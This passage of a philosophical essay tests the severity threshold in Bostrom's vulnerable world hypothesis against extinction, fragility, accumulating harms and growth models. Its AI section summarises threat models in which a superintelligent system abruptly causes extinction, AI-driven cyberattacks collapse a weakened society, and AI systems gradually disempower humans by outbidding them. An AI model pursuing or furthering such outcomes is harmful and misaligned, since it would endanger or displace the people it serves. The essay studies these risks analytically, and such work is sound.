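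### Would extinction be a better line?

Bostrom also describes, but does not adopt, a stricter "existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis". On this version, an existential catastrophe occurs by default at some level of technology. An existential catastrophe is either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent loss of its potential to create value.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known argument for treating extinction as special. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, though he expected most people to think the opposite. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so civilized history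 so far may be only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and killing everyone would prevent the rest.

Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate by Matheny that 10¹⁶ people could exist in the future if humanity stays on Earth. On that figure, extinction would prevent over a million future lives for every person it killed. There is no similar jump in harm at 15 per cent, because going from 14 to 16 per cent of the world's population killed adds 166 million deaths, as many as going from 4 to 6 per cent.

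Parfit's argument works only if failing to bring future people into existence counts as a loss. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born. If she is right, the last 1 per cent of deaths may be about as bad as any other 1 per cent. There would then be no great jump in harm at extinction, and still none at 15 per cent.

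Another natural place to draw the line is the point at which civilization can no longer recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment from terrible but recoverable disasters. They say a catastrophe may be non-existential if people survive, can rebuild enough of civilization, and keep or regain meaningful control over their future. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity could fall on either side of this line, depending on what it did to the survivors.

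Nobody knows how large a disaster would have to be to prevent recovery. Cremer and Kemp say it is unknown whether a single global catastrophe could fundamentally change humanity's course, and they call the usual division between existential and catastrophic risks "hazy and arbitrary". If smaller disasters make later extinction more likely, Parfit's argument applies to them too. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a disaster that raised the chance of extinction by one in a million would reduce the expected number of future lives by 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today. The added risk presumably grows with the size of the disaster, but there is no known reason for it to jump at 15 per cent.

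The choice of line also affects which dangers look most serious. Bostrom thinks technology is plausibly a greater threat than nature, but finds this less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp report a best guess of 0 to 0.05 per cent per century for the risk of extinction from natural hazards. Several researchers put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six or higher, mostly from human activity. Natural disasters are a much more serious risk at lower death tolls, as the Black Death showed.

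### Four worlds

Suppose four worlds each have 8.3 billion people and remain in the semi-anarchic default condition. The probabilities are real chances and don't reflect ignorance, deaths are the only harm, and 95 per cent counts as "extremely likely". The last three columns give the verdict on each world under three possible severity thresholds.

| World | What happens | Expected deaths | 15 per cent | 10 per cent | Extinction |
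| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95 per cent chance that 16 per cent die | 1.26 billion | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| B | 95 per cent chance that everyone dies | 7.89 billion | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| C | 14 per cent are certain to die | 1.16 billion | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| D | 50 per cent chance that everyone dies | 4.15 billion | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |

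A and B fall in the same category under Bostrom's threshold, although B has more than six times as many expected deaths. D does not count as vulnerable, although it has more than three times as many expected deaths as A. If extinction also prevents 10¹⁶ future lives, D is about four million times as bad as A.

Moving the severity threshold wouldn't make D vulnerable, because killing everyone is already as severe as a disaster can be and D falls short only on probability. Lowering the probability cut-off to 50 per cent would make D vulnerable, but a world with a 50 per cent chance of losing 15 per cent of its people would then count as vulnerable too. That world has 623 million expected deaths, little more than half as many as C, which would still not count as vulnerable.

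Wherever the cut-offs for severity and probability are set, some worlds that don't count as vulnerable will have more expected deaths than some that do. On a graph with severity on one axis and probability on the other, the vulnerable worlds fill a rectangle in the top right corner. Worlds with the same number of expected deaths lie on a curve, because a disaster that is half as likely has to kill twice as many people.

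Expected deaths are not a perfect measure either. Cremer and Kemp note that the probabilities of extreme disasters are often little more than guesses, and that multiplying them by enormous stakes can lead to absurd conclusions. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that its expected value still exceeds that of the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a simple threshold or plausibility test could keep researchers from pursuing such far-fetched possibilities.

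A probability cut-off can therefore be useful, but even a very low one could exclude the wizard. A cut-off of "extremely likely" also excludes a 50 per cent chance of extinction, which is not far-fetched.

### In defense of a fixed line

A threshold of 15 per cent can be arbitrary and still reflect a real difference, like the 38-degree line for a fever. Losing half of humanity is clearly different from losing one person in a million, even if 14 and 16 per cent are nearly the same. This is a good defense of having a concept of devastation, but not of using it alone to decide how much to spend on prevention.

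A high threshold might also make it harder for governments to misuse the argument. If every moderate harm strengthened the case for drastic measures, a government that wanted such measures could always find a reason for them. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States passed the Patriot Act, which allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for each disaster's size and severity.

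Hobson and Corry (2023) express a similar worry in *Existential security* about treating risks as security threats. A threat is direct and looming, but a risk can be distant and uncertain, so a government that claims exceptional powers against risks may always have a reason to use them. They regard Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where this could lead.

Bostrom thinks even a small probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true gives some reason for stronger governance. He therefore doesn't use his threshold as a strict test that would allow exceptional powers only when devastation is nearly certain.

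The 15 per cent figure has attracted little criticism. Hanson, Cremer and Kemp, and Hobson and Corry object to the policies or the reasoning behind them but don't dispute the number. Ćirković quotes the definition and presents his own proposals as additions to Bostrom's. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) describes a spectrum of human-made threats ranging from civilizational collapse to human extinction.

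Some writers describe the hypothesis in terms that fit the existential-risk version better than the one Bostrom chose, which has a lower threshold. Nielsen summarizes it as the idea that intelligent species may almost inevitably find technologies that cause them to "wipe themselves out", and Cremer and Kemp present Bostrom's proposals as a response to "existential threats".

In their 2021 essay, Bostrom and van der Merwe give no numerical threshold for civilizational devastation but, as Cremer and Kemp point out, still ask influential readers to consider fundamental changes to policing and global governance. Their recommendation evidently doesn't depend on exactly where the threshold is.

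### Do partial measures look worthless?

A threshold can make a measure that saves many lives look useless. Bostrom says that anarchy is a matter of degree, and policing can also improve by degrees. Suppose 8,300 people each try to kill a million others, enough to kill all 8.3 billion people. If the police stop 80 per cent of the attackers, they save 6.64 billion lives but do not prevent devastation, because 1.66 billion people, or 20 per cent of humanity, still die. If the police stop 90 per cent, they save another 830 million lives and reduce the toll to 10 per cent.

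Someone who cared only about preventing devastation would value the improvement that saved 830 million people but not the policing that saved 6.64 billion. "Sufficiently" leaving the default condition would mean stopping just over 85 per cent of the attackers, a point that is special only because the death toll there falls below 15 per cent.

Some of Bostrom's judgments about partial measures depend on this way of counting. His doubts about halving the apocalyptic residual, and about making people much more altruistic, concern the probability of devastation, not the number of deaths. In the example above, halving the number of attackers would save 4.15 billion lives but would not prevent devastation, because half of humanity would still die.

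Bostrom still says that people trying to protect civilization might be wise to start with "partial solutions and low-hanging fruits". In biotechnology, they could track important materials and equipment, require suppliers to know more about their customers, strengthen the treaty against biological weapons, and protect whistleblowers. If a dangerous technology is hard to use at first, screening the few specialists who can use it could make a "meaningful dent" in the risk during its first few years.

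Bostrom also values small delays. A researcher who brings a dangerous discovery forward by a month could do harm if the technology poses a significant risk every month until good defenses exist. If that risk were 1 per cent a month, each month of delay would reduce the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, provided the defenses still arrived on time. The High-tech Panopticon could also be partial, with only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wearing the tags.

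The hypothesis describes what would happen if the world stayed in the semi-anarchic default condition. It doesn't imply that such measures are useless, so someone could believe it and still count every life they save.

When Bostrom calls a measure partial, he mostly means that it would protect against some black balls and not others. Tracking laboratory equipment, for example, would do nothing to prevent a nuclear first strike. A measure can also be partial because it makes many disasters less deadly without preventing any of them. Some measures he lists could work this way, such as better air filters, outbreak monitoring and stronger public health systems, but he recommends them to protect civilization from black balls. If better filters cut a pandemic's death toll from 500 million to 50 million, they would save 450 million lives. Neither toll reaches his threshold of 15 per cent of humanity,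 so those lives would have to count as a side benefit.

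## Can several moderately harmful technologies together count as a black ball?

A disaster that kills 500 million people falls below the threshold for civilizational devastation. Three such disasters, each caused by a different technology, would kill 1.5 billion people, or 18 per cent of humanity, which exceeds the threshold. None of the three technologies would have to be a black ball. Whether the hypothesis covers this case depends on Bostrom's wording, which varies between definitions.

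### One technology or many

| Wording | Where it appears | Can several gray balls qualify together? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "at least one black ball" | Urn version of the hypothesis | No |
| "a set of capabilities" | Formal version | Yes |
| "some technology" | Type-0 and Type-1 | No |
| "some level of technology" | Informal version, Type-2a and Type-2b | Yes |

Bostrom defines a black ball as "a technology", in the singular. If a world's only danger came from three gray balls acting together, the urn version of the hypothesis would be false of that world, but the formal version could be true. Bostrom probably didn't intend this difference, since he presents the two versions as the same idea stated with different precision, and later says he defined the hypothesis in terms of "a black-ball technology".

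"Safe first strike" fits only if a black ball can be a combination of technologies. Submarine-tracking technology destroys nothing by itself, and nuclear weapons are a gray ball, but a state that has both may be able to attack without fear of retaliation. Bostrom writes elsewhere that the properties of "a technology set" can strengthen incentives for destructive use.

The narrower wording of Type-1 does not easily fit one of Bostrom's own scenarios, in which a biology laboratory publishes a result in *Science* and a blogger then explains how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Neither the result nor the blogger's idea would be enough alone. One could call the finished recipe a single technology, but then any combination of gray balls could count as a black ball if someone gave it a name.

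If we instead call the last ball drawn the black one, then which technology counts as black depends on the order of invention. Suppose three technologies each add five percentage points to a death toll. Whichever one people invent last takes the total to 15 per cent and looks black. Bostrom's elastic bands between balls don't solve this problem, because they don't change the inventions' combined effect.

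### Slow harm and the word "event"

On Bostrom's definition, devastation has to be a "destructive event". The event can be gradual, since he counts "worse global warming", which would take decades. But the definition has to exclude some harm that accumulates over time. About 60 million people die each year, so ordinary deaths add up to 15 per cent of today's population roughly every 21 years, and nobody would call that the devastation of civilization.

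Bostrom uses the term "bleeding world hypothesis" for the idea that the world is steadily losing value at a significant rate, for example because people are dying of old age or suffering in ways that better technology could prevent. He mentions it in a note, as a reason why natural processes might do more damage than technology, and doesn't include it among the vulnerabilities.

So the formal version can cover harm from many gray balls as long as the harm eventually amounts to an event, but a decline that never does is much harder to fit in.

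### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (*Futures*, 2020), David Manheim proposes a "fifth possibility" alongside Bostrom's four types, in which white and gray balls accumulate until civilization is so fragile that it collapses by default. The article compares civilization to a robot searching a landscape for rewards. The robot may fall into a trap, which corresponds to a black ball, or dig so much that the ground gives way.

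The argument begins with the number of things a system depends on. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbors. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized chips, internet access and software on distant servers. If a system stops when any one of its parts fails, and the parts fail independently, the risks compound in the same way as repeated gambles. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a farm that depends on three parts has a 3 per cent chance of stopping that year, and one that depends on 100 has a 63 per cent chance.

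Backups would reduce these figures, but Manheim expects firms to buy too few of them. A firm can lose no more than its own value, although its collapse may also ruin its customers and suppliers. It therefore buys only as much safety as is worthwhile for the firm, which is less than would be worthwhile for society. Resilience is a public good, and Manheim compares its undersupply to the pollution in Bostrom's climate example.

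Engineers also tend to prepare for the failures they expect. Computer networks are robust because people designed them to survive known faults, but this doesn't protect them from unknown ones. In an ecosystem, several species can often fill the same role, so a disease that kills one may spare the others. Engineers usually remove that kind of duplication because it is inefficient. When they keep a backup, it is often nearly identical to the original and can fail for the same reason.

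Fragile systems break all the time without ending civilization. For breakdowns to become a collapse, Manheim says, three more things have to be true:

- People cannot return to simpler systems, because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have left.
- Failures are rare enough that people build several layers of new systems on top of a weak one before it breaks.
- Failures spread from system to system, or many systems share a weak point.

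Under the second condition, moderate spending on safety makes small failures rarer, so people get fewer warnings, and the failures that do occur hit larger and more entangled systems. Manheim (2018) called this a "complexity overhang" in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, an early draft of the article.

The third condition has the largest effect on the odds of all the systems failing together. Suppose food, power and communications each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in a million years. If all three rely on one component that has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, they fail together about once a century.

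Shared weak points do exist. In 2011, carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the Japanese tsunami had shut down. Manheim also cites research that found that 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers to consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms depended on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

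### Is fragility inevitable?

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. But given unlimited time, even a tiny constant risk would make such a shock almost certain, with no increase in fragility.

The 2018 draft's more distinctive claim is that "ever-smaller shocks" become enough to destroy civilization. Suppose a shock half as large is twice as common. Each halving of the largest shock that civilization can survive then doubles the annual risk, so ten halvings would raise it from one in 10,000 to about one in ten.

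Manheim accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of three assumptions is false. The first is that at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications, will keep giving up robustness for efficiency. The second is that economic growth will not make resources so plentiful that robustness becomes cheap. The third is that weaknesses will stay hard to find, because otherwise people could fix them one by one.

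The supply-chain evidence shows that hidden dependence is fairly common, but not that it is growing, and a shortage of car paint is far less serious than the end of civilization. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet. The examples are good evidence that fragility can build up unnoticed, but weaker evidence that it must do so.

### Which type would a fragile world be?

Manheim suggests that fragile worlds would be "a subclass or example" of vulnerable ones. If continued invention leads to collapse by default, Bostrom's formal version of the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, even if no single technology could destroy civilization. Bostrom's phrase "a set of capabilities" supports this reading.

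The fit is better than Manheim allows, because the article describes Bostrom's hypothesis as about extinction. The 2018 draft conceded that some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-complete loss of food supplies, unless the fight over what was left destroyed it too. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent can be met even if such a group survives.

A fragile world is harder to place among the four types. Type-2b comes closest, because very many firms have an incentive to save money on backups, which is slightly damaging. The remedies are similar too, since Manheim thinks global governance would help and preventive policing would not, much as in the "worse global warming" scenario.

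But in Type-2b the combined effect of the actions is devastation, whereas in a fragile world it is only a high chance of devastation, because a shock must still trigger the collapse. This is a small obstacle, since Bostrom already lets the harm in Type-2a be probabilistic. The need for a shock also solves the problem of the word "event", because the collapse is sudden even though fragility builds up slowly.

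The assumption that weaknesses are hard to find is more difficult to fit into Bostrom's types. He separates Type-0 from the others by whether well-coordinated people would still have gone ahead. If firms know that their supply chains are fragile, and each leaves the problem to the others, the result is Type-2b. If nobody could have foreseen the danger even with perfect coordination, the result is bad luck, which belongs in Type-0. But Type-0 requires "some technology" with a hidden risk, and here the risk lies in a combination. An unforeseen collapse that no single technology causes therefore fits none of the four definitions, although it could make the formal hypothesis true.

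Changing "some technology" to "some level of technology" in Type-0 would make it cover harm from several technologies together, and Bostrom would have little reason to object. In one of his notes, he looks for black balls in other species by treating evolutionary adaptations as inventions. A species that specializes in a narrow niche may permanently lose the traits it would need to live anywhere else, and then die out. Each adaptation was an advantage at the time, which is very close to what Manheim fears for technology.

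### Accumulating harm from AI

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a similar argument about AI. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes what she calls the decisive type, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or permanent ruin. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are "bad in sum".

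On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. AI systems damage different parts of society, such as markets, elections and power grids. The damage spreads through the connections between them, and each new disruption makes the next one harder to absorb.

Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate. Governments can't organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into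 larger wars.

Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor, and that part of the scenario is Type-2b. But whoever attacks the power grids may belong to the apocalyptic residual, as in Type-1, and the states that go to war are powerful actors with incentives, as in Type-2a. The four types sort dangers by who causes the harm, but in this scenario several groups cause it together.

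Suppose that in such a crisis terrorists kill 5 per cent of humanity with engineered germs, wars between states kill another 5 per cent, and failing hospitals and food supplies kill 5 per cent more. The total is 1.245 billion people, just enough to count as devastation. But each vulnerability type requires its own kind of actor or accident to produce the devastation, and none of the three causes comes near the threshold alone. If this outcome were extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition, the formal hypothesis would be true of a world with no Type-0, Type-1, Type-2a or Type-2b vulnerability.

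Bostrom never says his list is complete. He adds Type-0 at the end, after noticing that accidents don't fit the others, and he could add a mixed type the same way.

Kasirzadeh gives no death toll, but a collapse on this scale would almost certainly cross one of Bostrom's thresholds. Very little before the cyberattack would count toward them, because unemployment, surveillance and distrust can all get worse while GDP rises and nobody dies. Bostrom's types would also leave out the most important fact about the scenario, that a healthier society might have recovered from the same cyberattack after a bad month.

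She considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and affected economies everywhere. The objection is weaker against Bostrom's standard than against hers, because his doesn't require the devastation to be permanent. She also mentions a milder version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, which is closer to his standard.

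Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to monitor them, and she proposes computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Without such tests, the 2040 scenario shows how small harms could combine but gives little evidence of how likely they are to do so. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh relies on the distinction to argue that people who debate AI safety consider too few of the ways a threat could come about.

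Her hypothesis includes a trigger, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harms that may never have one. Daily use of AI may slowly change what people believe and how much they rely on it, reinforce biases in institutional decisions, and expand the collection of personal data, without any single event that clearly breaks a safety requirement. However large such harms became, it would be hard to say when civilization had been devastated.

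### Losing influence while GDP grows

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme case of harm without an event. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

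If AI can do all of this work better or more cheaply, those who keep relying on humans will lose out to those who don't. States that rely on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive because they don't depend on taxing the population.

The systems can also make one another worse. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. If the state instead taxes AI and supports everyone who has lost a job, people become dependent on a government that no longer needs them. None of this requires an AI system that seeks power, or any sudden advance.

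Type-2b describes the incentives very well. Large numbers of companies, officials and consumers each have a reason to hand one more task to a machine, and each decision makes little difference. The definition fits less well in placing these incentives in the semi-anarchic default condition. A government with AI police and near-total surveillance would no longer meet the policing part of that condition, yet its citizens could be losing influence faster than anyone else.

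The larger difficulty is whether the outcome counts as devastation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them, and humanity might die out. Deaths would eventually pass 15 per cent of the population, though perhaps too slowly to form a single event. GDP might never fall. If world output grew tenfold while the share going to people dropped from 100 to 5 per cent, people's combined income would halve despite the growth in GDP.

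In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and safe but lose influence. If output grows tenfold and people's share drops to 20 per cent, they are on average twice as well off, assuming the population stays the same, but four fifths of the economy serves purposes that aren't theirs. This would not count as harm on either of Bostrom's measures. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same possibility, in which people remain numerous and prosperous and no civilization-scale catastrophe occurs. They propose a scale of human influence from 0 to 1, and count people as permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to regain lost influence. A society's place on the scale depends partly on value judgments, such as which kinds of influence matter and whose.

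Bostrom's stricter, existential-risk version of the hypothesis covers the "permanent blighting" of humanity's potential, which doesn't have to involve deaths. He says, for example, that completely stopping technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. Relative disempowerment could therefore meet this stricter standard without reaching either of the figures that define devastation.

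Bostrom could reply that devastation includes anything "at least as bad as" the figures in his definition, and a permanent loss of humanity's potential surely is. Only the word "event" would then keep this outcome from counting as devastation. He might also doubt that the outcome is extremely likely. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk only "substantial", and the example of oil states supports just one part of a long argument.

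### Social and cultural dangers

Ćirković raises the possibility that the largest threats to civilization, unlike easy nukes, will be social and cultural, with no "spectacular cataclysm". His example is a technology that distorts public discussion worldwide, like today's deepfakes but far more powerful. He presents this as a possible objection to his own plan to map dangerous technologies in advance, since such dangers would be extremely hard to model. He replies that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, but he doesn't deny that the largest threats may be of this kind.

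Bostrom's defenders can reply that the hypothesis already covers these cases, because Bostrom uses "technology" in its broadest sense, which includes ideologies, memes, institutional designs and ways of organizing people. A new idea for running a criminal gang could be a black ball, and he suggests that a clever use of cryptography and economic incentives might make such gangs much larger or more harmful. His "runaway mob" needs no machine. On this reading, just-in-time production is an organizational technique that could be the black ball in a fragile world, and replacing workers with AI wherever it is cheaper could be the black ball behind gradual disempowerment.

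This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Bostrom considers only weapons and accidents. It also raises the problem of names again, because a "technology" as broad as just-in-time production is thousands of separate inventions and decisions, so there is no particular time when someone draws it from the urn.

A broad definition of technology also widens only the list of possible causes. An ideology that led its followers to kill 1.3 billion people would clearly qualify as a black ball if that was its default result. An ideology that left everyone alive and prosperous, but unable to question it or ever change course, would also be a technology in Bostrom's sense. But to call it a black ball, someone would still have to decide that the loss was as bad as 1.245 billion deaths, and that a slow change in people's beliefs was a destructive event.

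## Can the hypothesis be stated without a single line?

Bostrom presents his line for civilizational devastation as a choice. He says other readings of the phrase would yield "different versions" of the hypothesis, and he describes the existential-risk version before settling on a lower threshold. A reader who doesn't want to choose a single line can consider all the versions together.

### A version for every line

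Suppose a world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition at some level of technology. Let s be a number of deaths, and let G(s) be the probability of a disaster that kills at least s people. Each version of the hypothesis needs a severity s and a probability p, and it is true if

G(s) ≥ p

at some level of technology. Bostrom's version sets s at 15 per cent of the world's population, or 1.245 billion of 8.3 billion people. He sets p at "extremely likely", for which 95 per cent can again stand in. A version about extinction would raise s to 8.3 billion.

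G(s) can never rise as s increases, because any disaster that kills at least a billion people also kills at least a million. So if one version of the hypothesis is true, it stays true when its severity, its probability or both are lowered. A world with a 95 per cent chance of losing at least 15 per cent of its people has at least a 95 per cent chance of losing at least 10 per cent, and more than a 50 per cent chance of losing at least 15 per cent. It also follows that any version with a higher severity and a higher probability than a false one is false.

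Some versions can't be ranked this way. A 95 per cent chance of losing 15 per cent of humanity doesn't imply a 50 per cent chance of losing everyone, or the other way round. World A, one of the four worlds compared earlier, meets only the first standard, and world D meets only the second.

On a graph, G(s) is a curve that falls or stays level as s increases. Each version of the hypothesis depends only on whether the curve reaches a certain height at a certain severity. We could therefore settle every version if we knew the whole curve for every level of technology, but we can't infer much about the other versions just from Bostrom's being false.

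### One curve in numbers

Bostrom's discussion of Type-1 vulnerabilities gives enough detail to draw a curve. An illustrative one would treat his five death tolls for an unknown technology (a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone) as equally likely outcomes, and assume that one person uses the technology once before governments get it under control.

The table also shows what would happen if better policing made the attack half as likely, or if better medicine and shelters cut every death toll to a tenth.

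| Deaths | Probability with no measure | With better policing | With better medicine and shelters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 million | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| At least 100 million | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| At least 1 billion | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| At least 1.245 billion (Bostrom's line) | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 8.3 billion | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| **Expected deaths** | **1.88 billion** | **941 million** | **188 million** |

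Bostrom's version is false in all three columns, since the chance of losing 15 per cent of humanity never exceeds 20 per cent. Judged by that alone, neither policing nor medicine and shelters would change anything. But expected deaths, which are the area under the curve, ∫ G(s) ds, would fall by 941 million with policing and by almost 1.7 billion with medicine and shelters.

More generally, suppose a world of 8.3 billion people faces at most one disaster. If Bostrom's version is true of that world, expected deaths could range from 1.18 billion to 8.3 billion. If it is false, they could range from zero to 7.95 billion, because a 94.9 per cent chance of extinction is still below the 95 per cent threshold. The two ranges overlap so much that we learn little about how much harm to expect from knowing only whether his version is true.

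### Friendly and vulnerable worlds

Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is another attempt to get beyond one yes-or-no question. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable. Nielsen wanted an opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis that is interesting in itself, with a continuum of positions between the two. Using the logical negation of Bostrom's hypothesis would have guaranteed that exactly one of the two was true, but he considers that only a minor benefit.

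One way to describe the continuum is by the probability q that people will ever gain such capabilities. In a friendly world q is close to zero, and in a vulnerable one close to one. But q doesn't measure expected harm. World D has a 50 per cent chance of losing everyone, but extinction there is never near-inevitable, so q is zero and the world counts as friendly.

A world that is certain to lose 20 per cent of its people and then recover would also count as friendly, because Nielsen's threshold is the end of civilization. Bostrom's definition would make the same world vulnerable, since it requires only devastation. The two hypotheses are therefore not quite opposite ends of the same scale.

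Nielsen uses the contrast mainly to explain why people disagree about how to govern technology. For most of his life he implicitly believed in a friendly world, and thought people should pursue science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful applications. Taking Bostrom's hypothesis seriously has made him doubt that this approach should apply forever. A continuum suits such doubt because people can lose confidence slowly that the world is friendly.

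### Growth models with a continuous risk

Neither G(s) nor q includes the timing of a disaster, though Bostrom notes that many people would prefer even unavoidable devastation to come later. Some economists account for timing with a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year. In their models, innovation can raise or lower this rate, and nobody has to classify any particular technology as a black ball.

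Bostrom cites one such model in a note. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) asks how the theory of economic growth changes when new technologies can save or take lives as well as raise consumption. In a 2010 draft, Jones starts with a simple case in which each generation chooses how fast the economy grows, and faster growth means a higher death rate.

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, growth continues. In one of Jones's examples, consumption rises fivefold every generation, and his formula gives each person a 67 per cent chance of surviving into the second half of life. If extra consumption loses its value quickly, people eventually prefer safety. When its value falls somewhat faster than in the first example, with the same link between growth and death, growth stops once consumption is 11 times the level at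 which life is barely worth living.

In a later draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones admits that the simple model leaves out the deaths that technology prevents, which arguably outnumber those it causes. He therefore adds life-saving inventions and lets researchers choose which kind of invention to work on. In the 2010 version of this model, concern for safety might slow growth from 4 to 1 per cent a year, but it never stops growth.

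Jones also points out that the death rate has two possible meanings. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that 1 per cent of people die in each period, as with asbestos or lead paint, or that there is a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying at once. In a world of 8.3 billion people, expected deaths are 83 million either way, and the simple model treats the two cases alike, but their curves are very different. In the first case, G(s) is 100 per cent up to 83 million deaths and zero above that. In the second, it is 1 per cent up to 8.3 billion. A hazard rate can therefore lose information about severity, just as a single threshold does.

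Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider only existential catastrophes, so in their model a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. What varies is its probability. If δ is the hazard rate, the probability of surviving until time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(u) du)

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough for the total area under its curve to be finite. If technology stopped advancing at a level where the risk was 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of survival would be 37 per cent after 1,000 years and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

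Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can give up consumption to make the world safer. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so they accept risky technologies. As they get richer, they become willing to spend more on safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise for a time and then fall, as pollution does in a country that becomes rich enough to clean it up. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

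In their worked example, the risk of catastrophe today is about 0.1 per cent a year, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. If people never gave up consumption for safety, the annual risk would grow by 2 per cent a year, and the chance of catastrophe would pass 50 per cent after about 135 years and 95 per cent after about 205.

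This is similar to the "unless" clause in Bostrom's hypothesis, since catastrophe is nearly certain without safety measures but not with them. But the planner can spend a little more or less on safety each year, so the model works without a point at which the world has "sufficiently" left the default condition.

Bostrom's urn fits a different version of the model, in which the danger comes from introducing new technologies, not from living with existing ones. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, introducing them faster doesn't change the total risk, and stopping is safest. But if existing technologies are already dangerous, stopping leaves people exposed to them forever. In the abstract of a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

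That conclusion depends on people responding sensibly to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, faster growth can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. The conclusion also depends on the assumed link between growth and risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses milder links, including one with an upper limit on the hazard rate, and still finds a serious risk of extinction. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past case to show which link is right.

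### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Growth models describe the whole world with a few numbers, so they can't show why the same technology is more dangerous in one society than in another. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, offer a scheme that can. They argue that research on existential risk concentrates too much on single events that would kill everyone quickly, and they use a formula familiar from the study of disasters:

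existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as a new germ. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. Bostrom uses "vulnerability" differently, for a whole situation that leads to devastation by default.

Liu and colleagues use the formula mainly to classify dangers, but it can also be used to calculate expected deaths. Suppose a germ has a 10 per cent chance of escaping from a laboratory, would infect 60 per cent of humanity and would kill 5 per cent of the people it infected. Expected deaths are 24.9 million (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 8.3 billion), and halving any of the three factors would halve that number.

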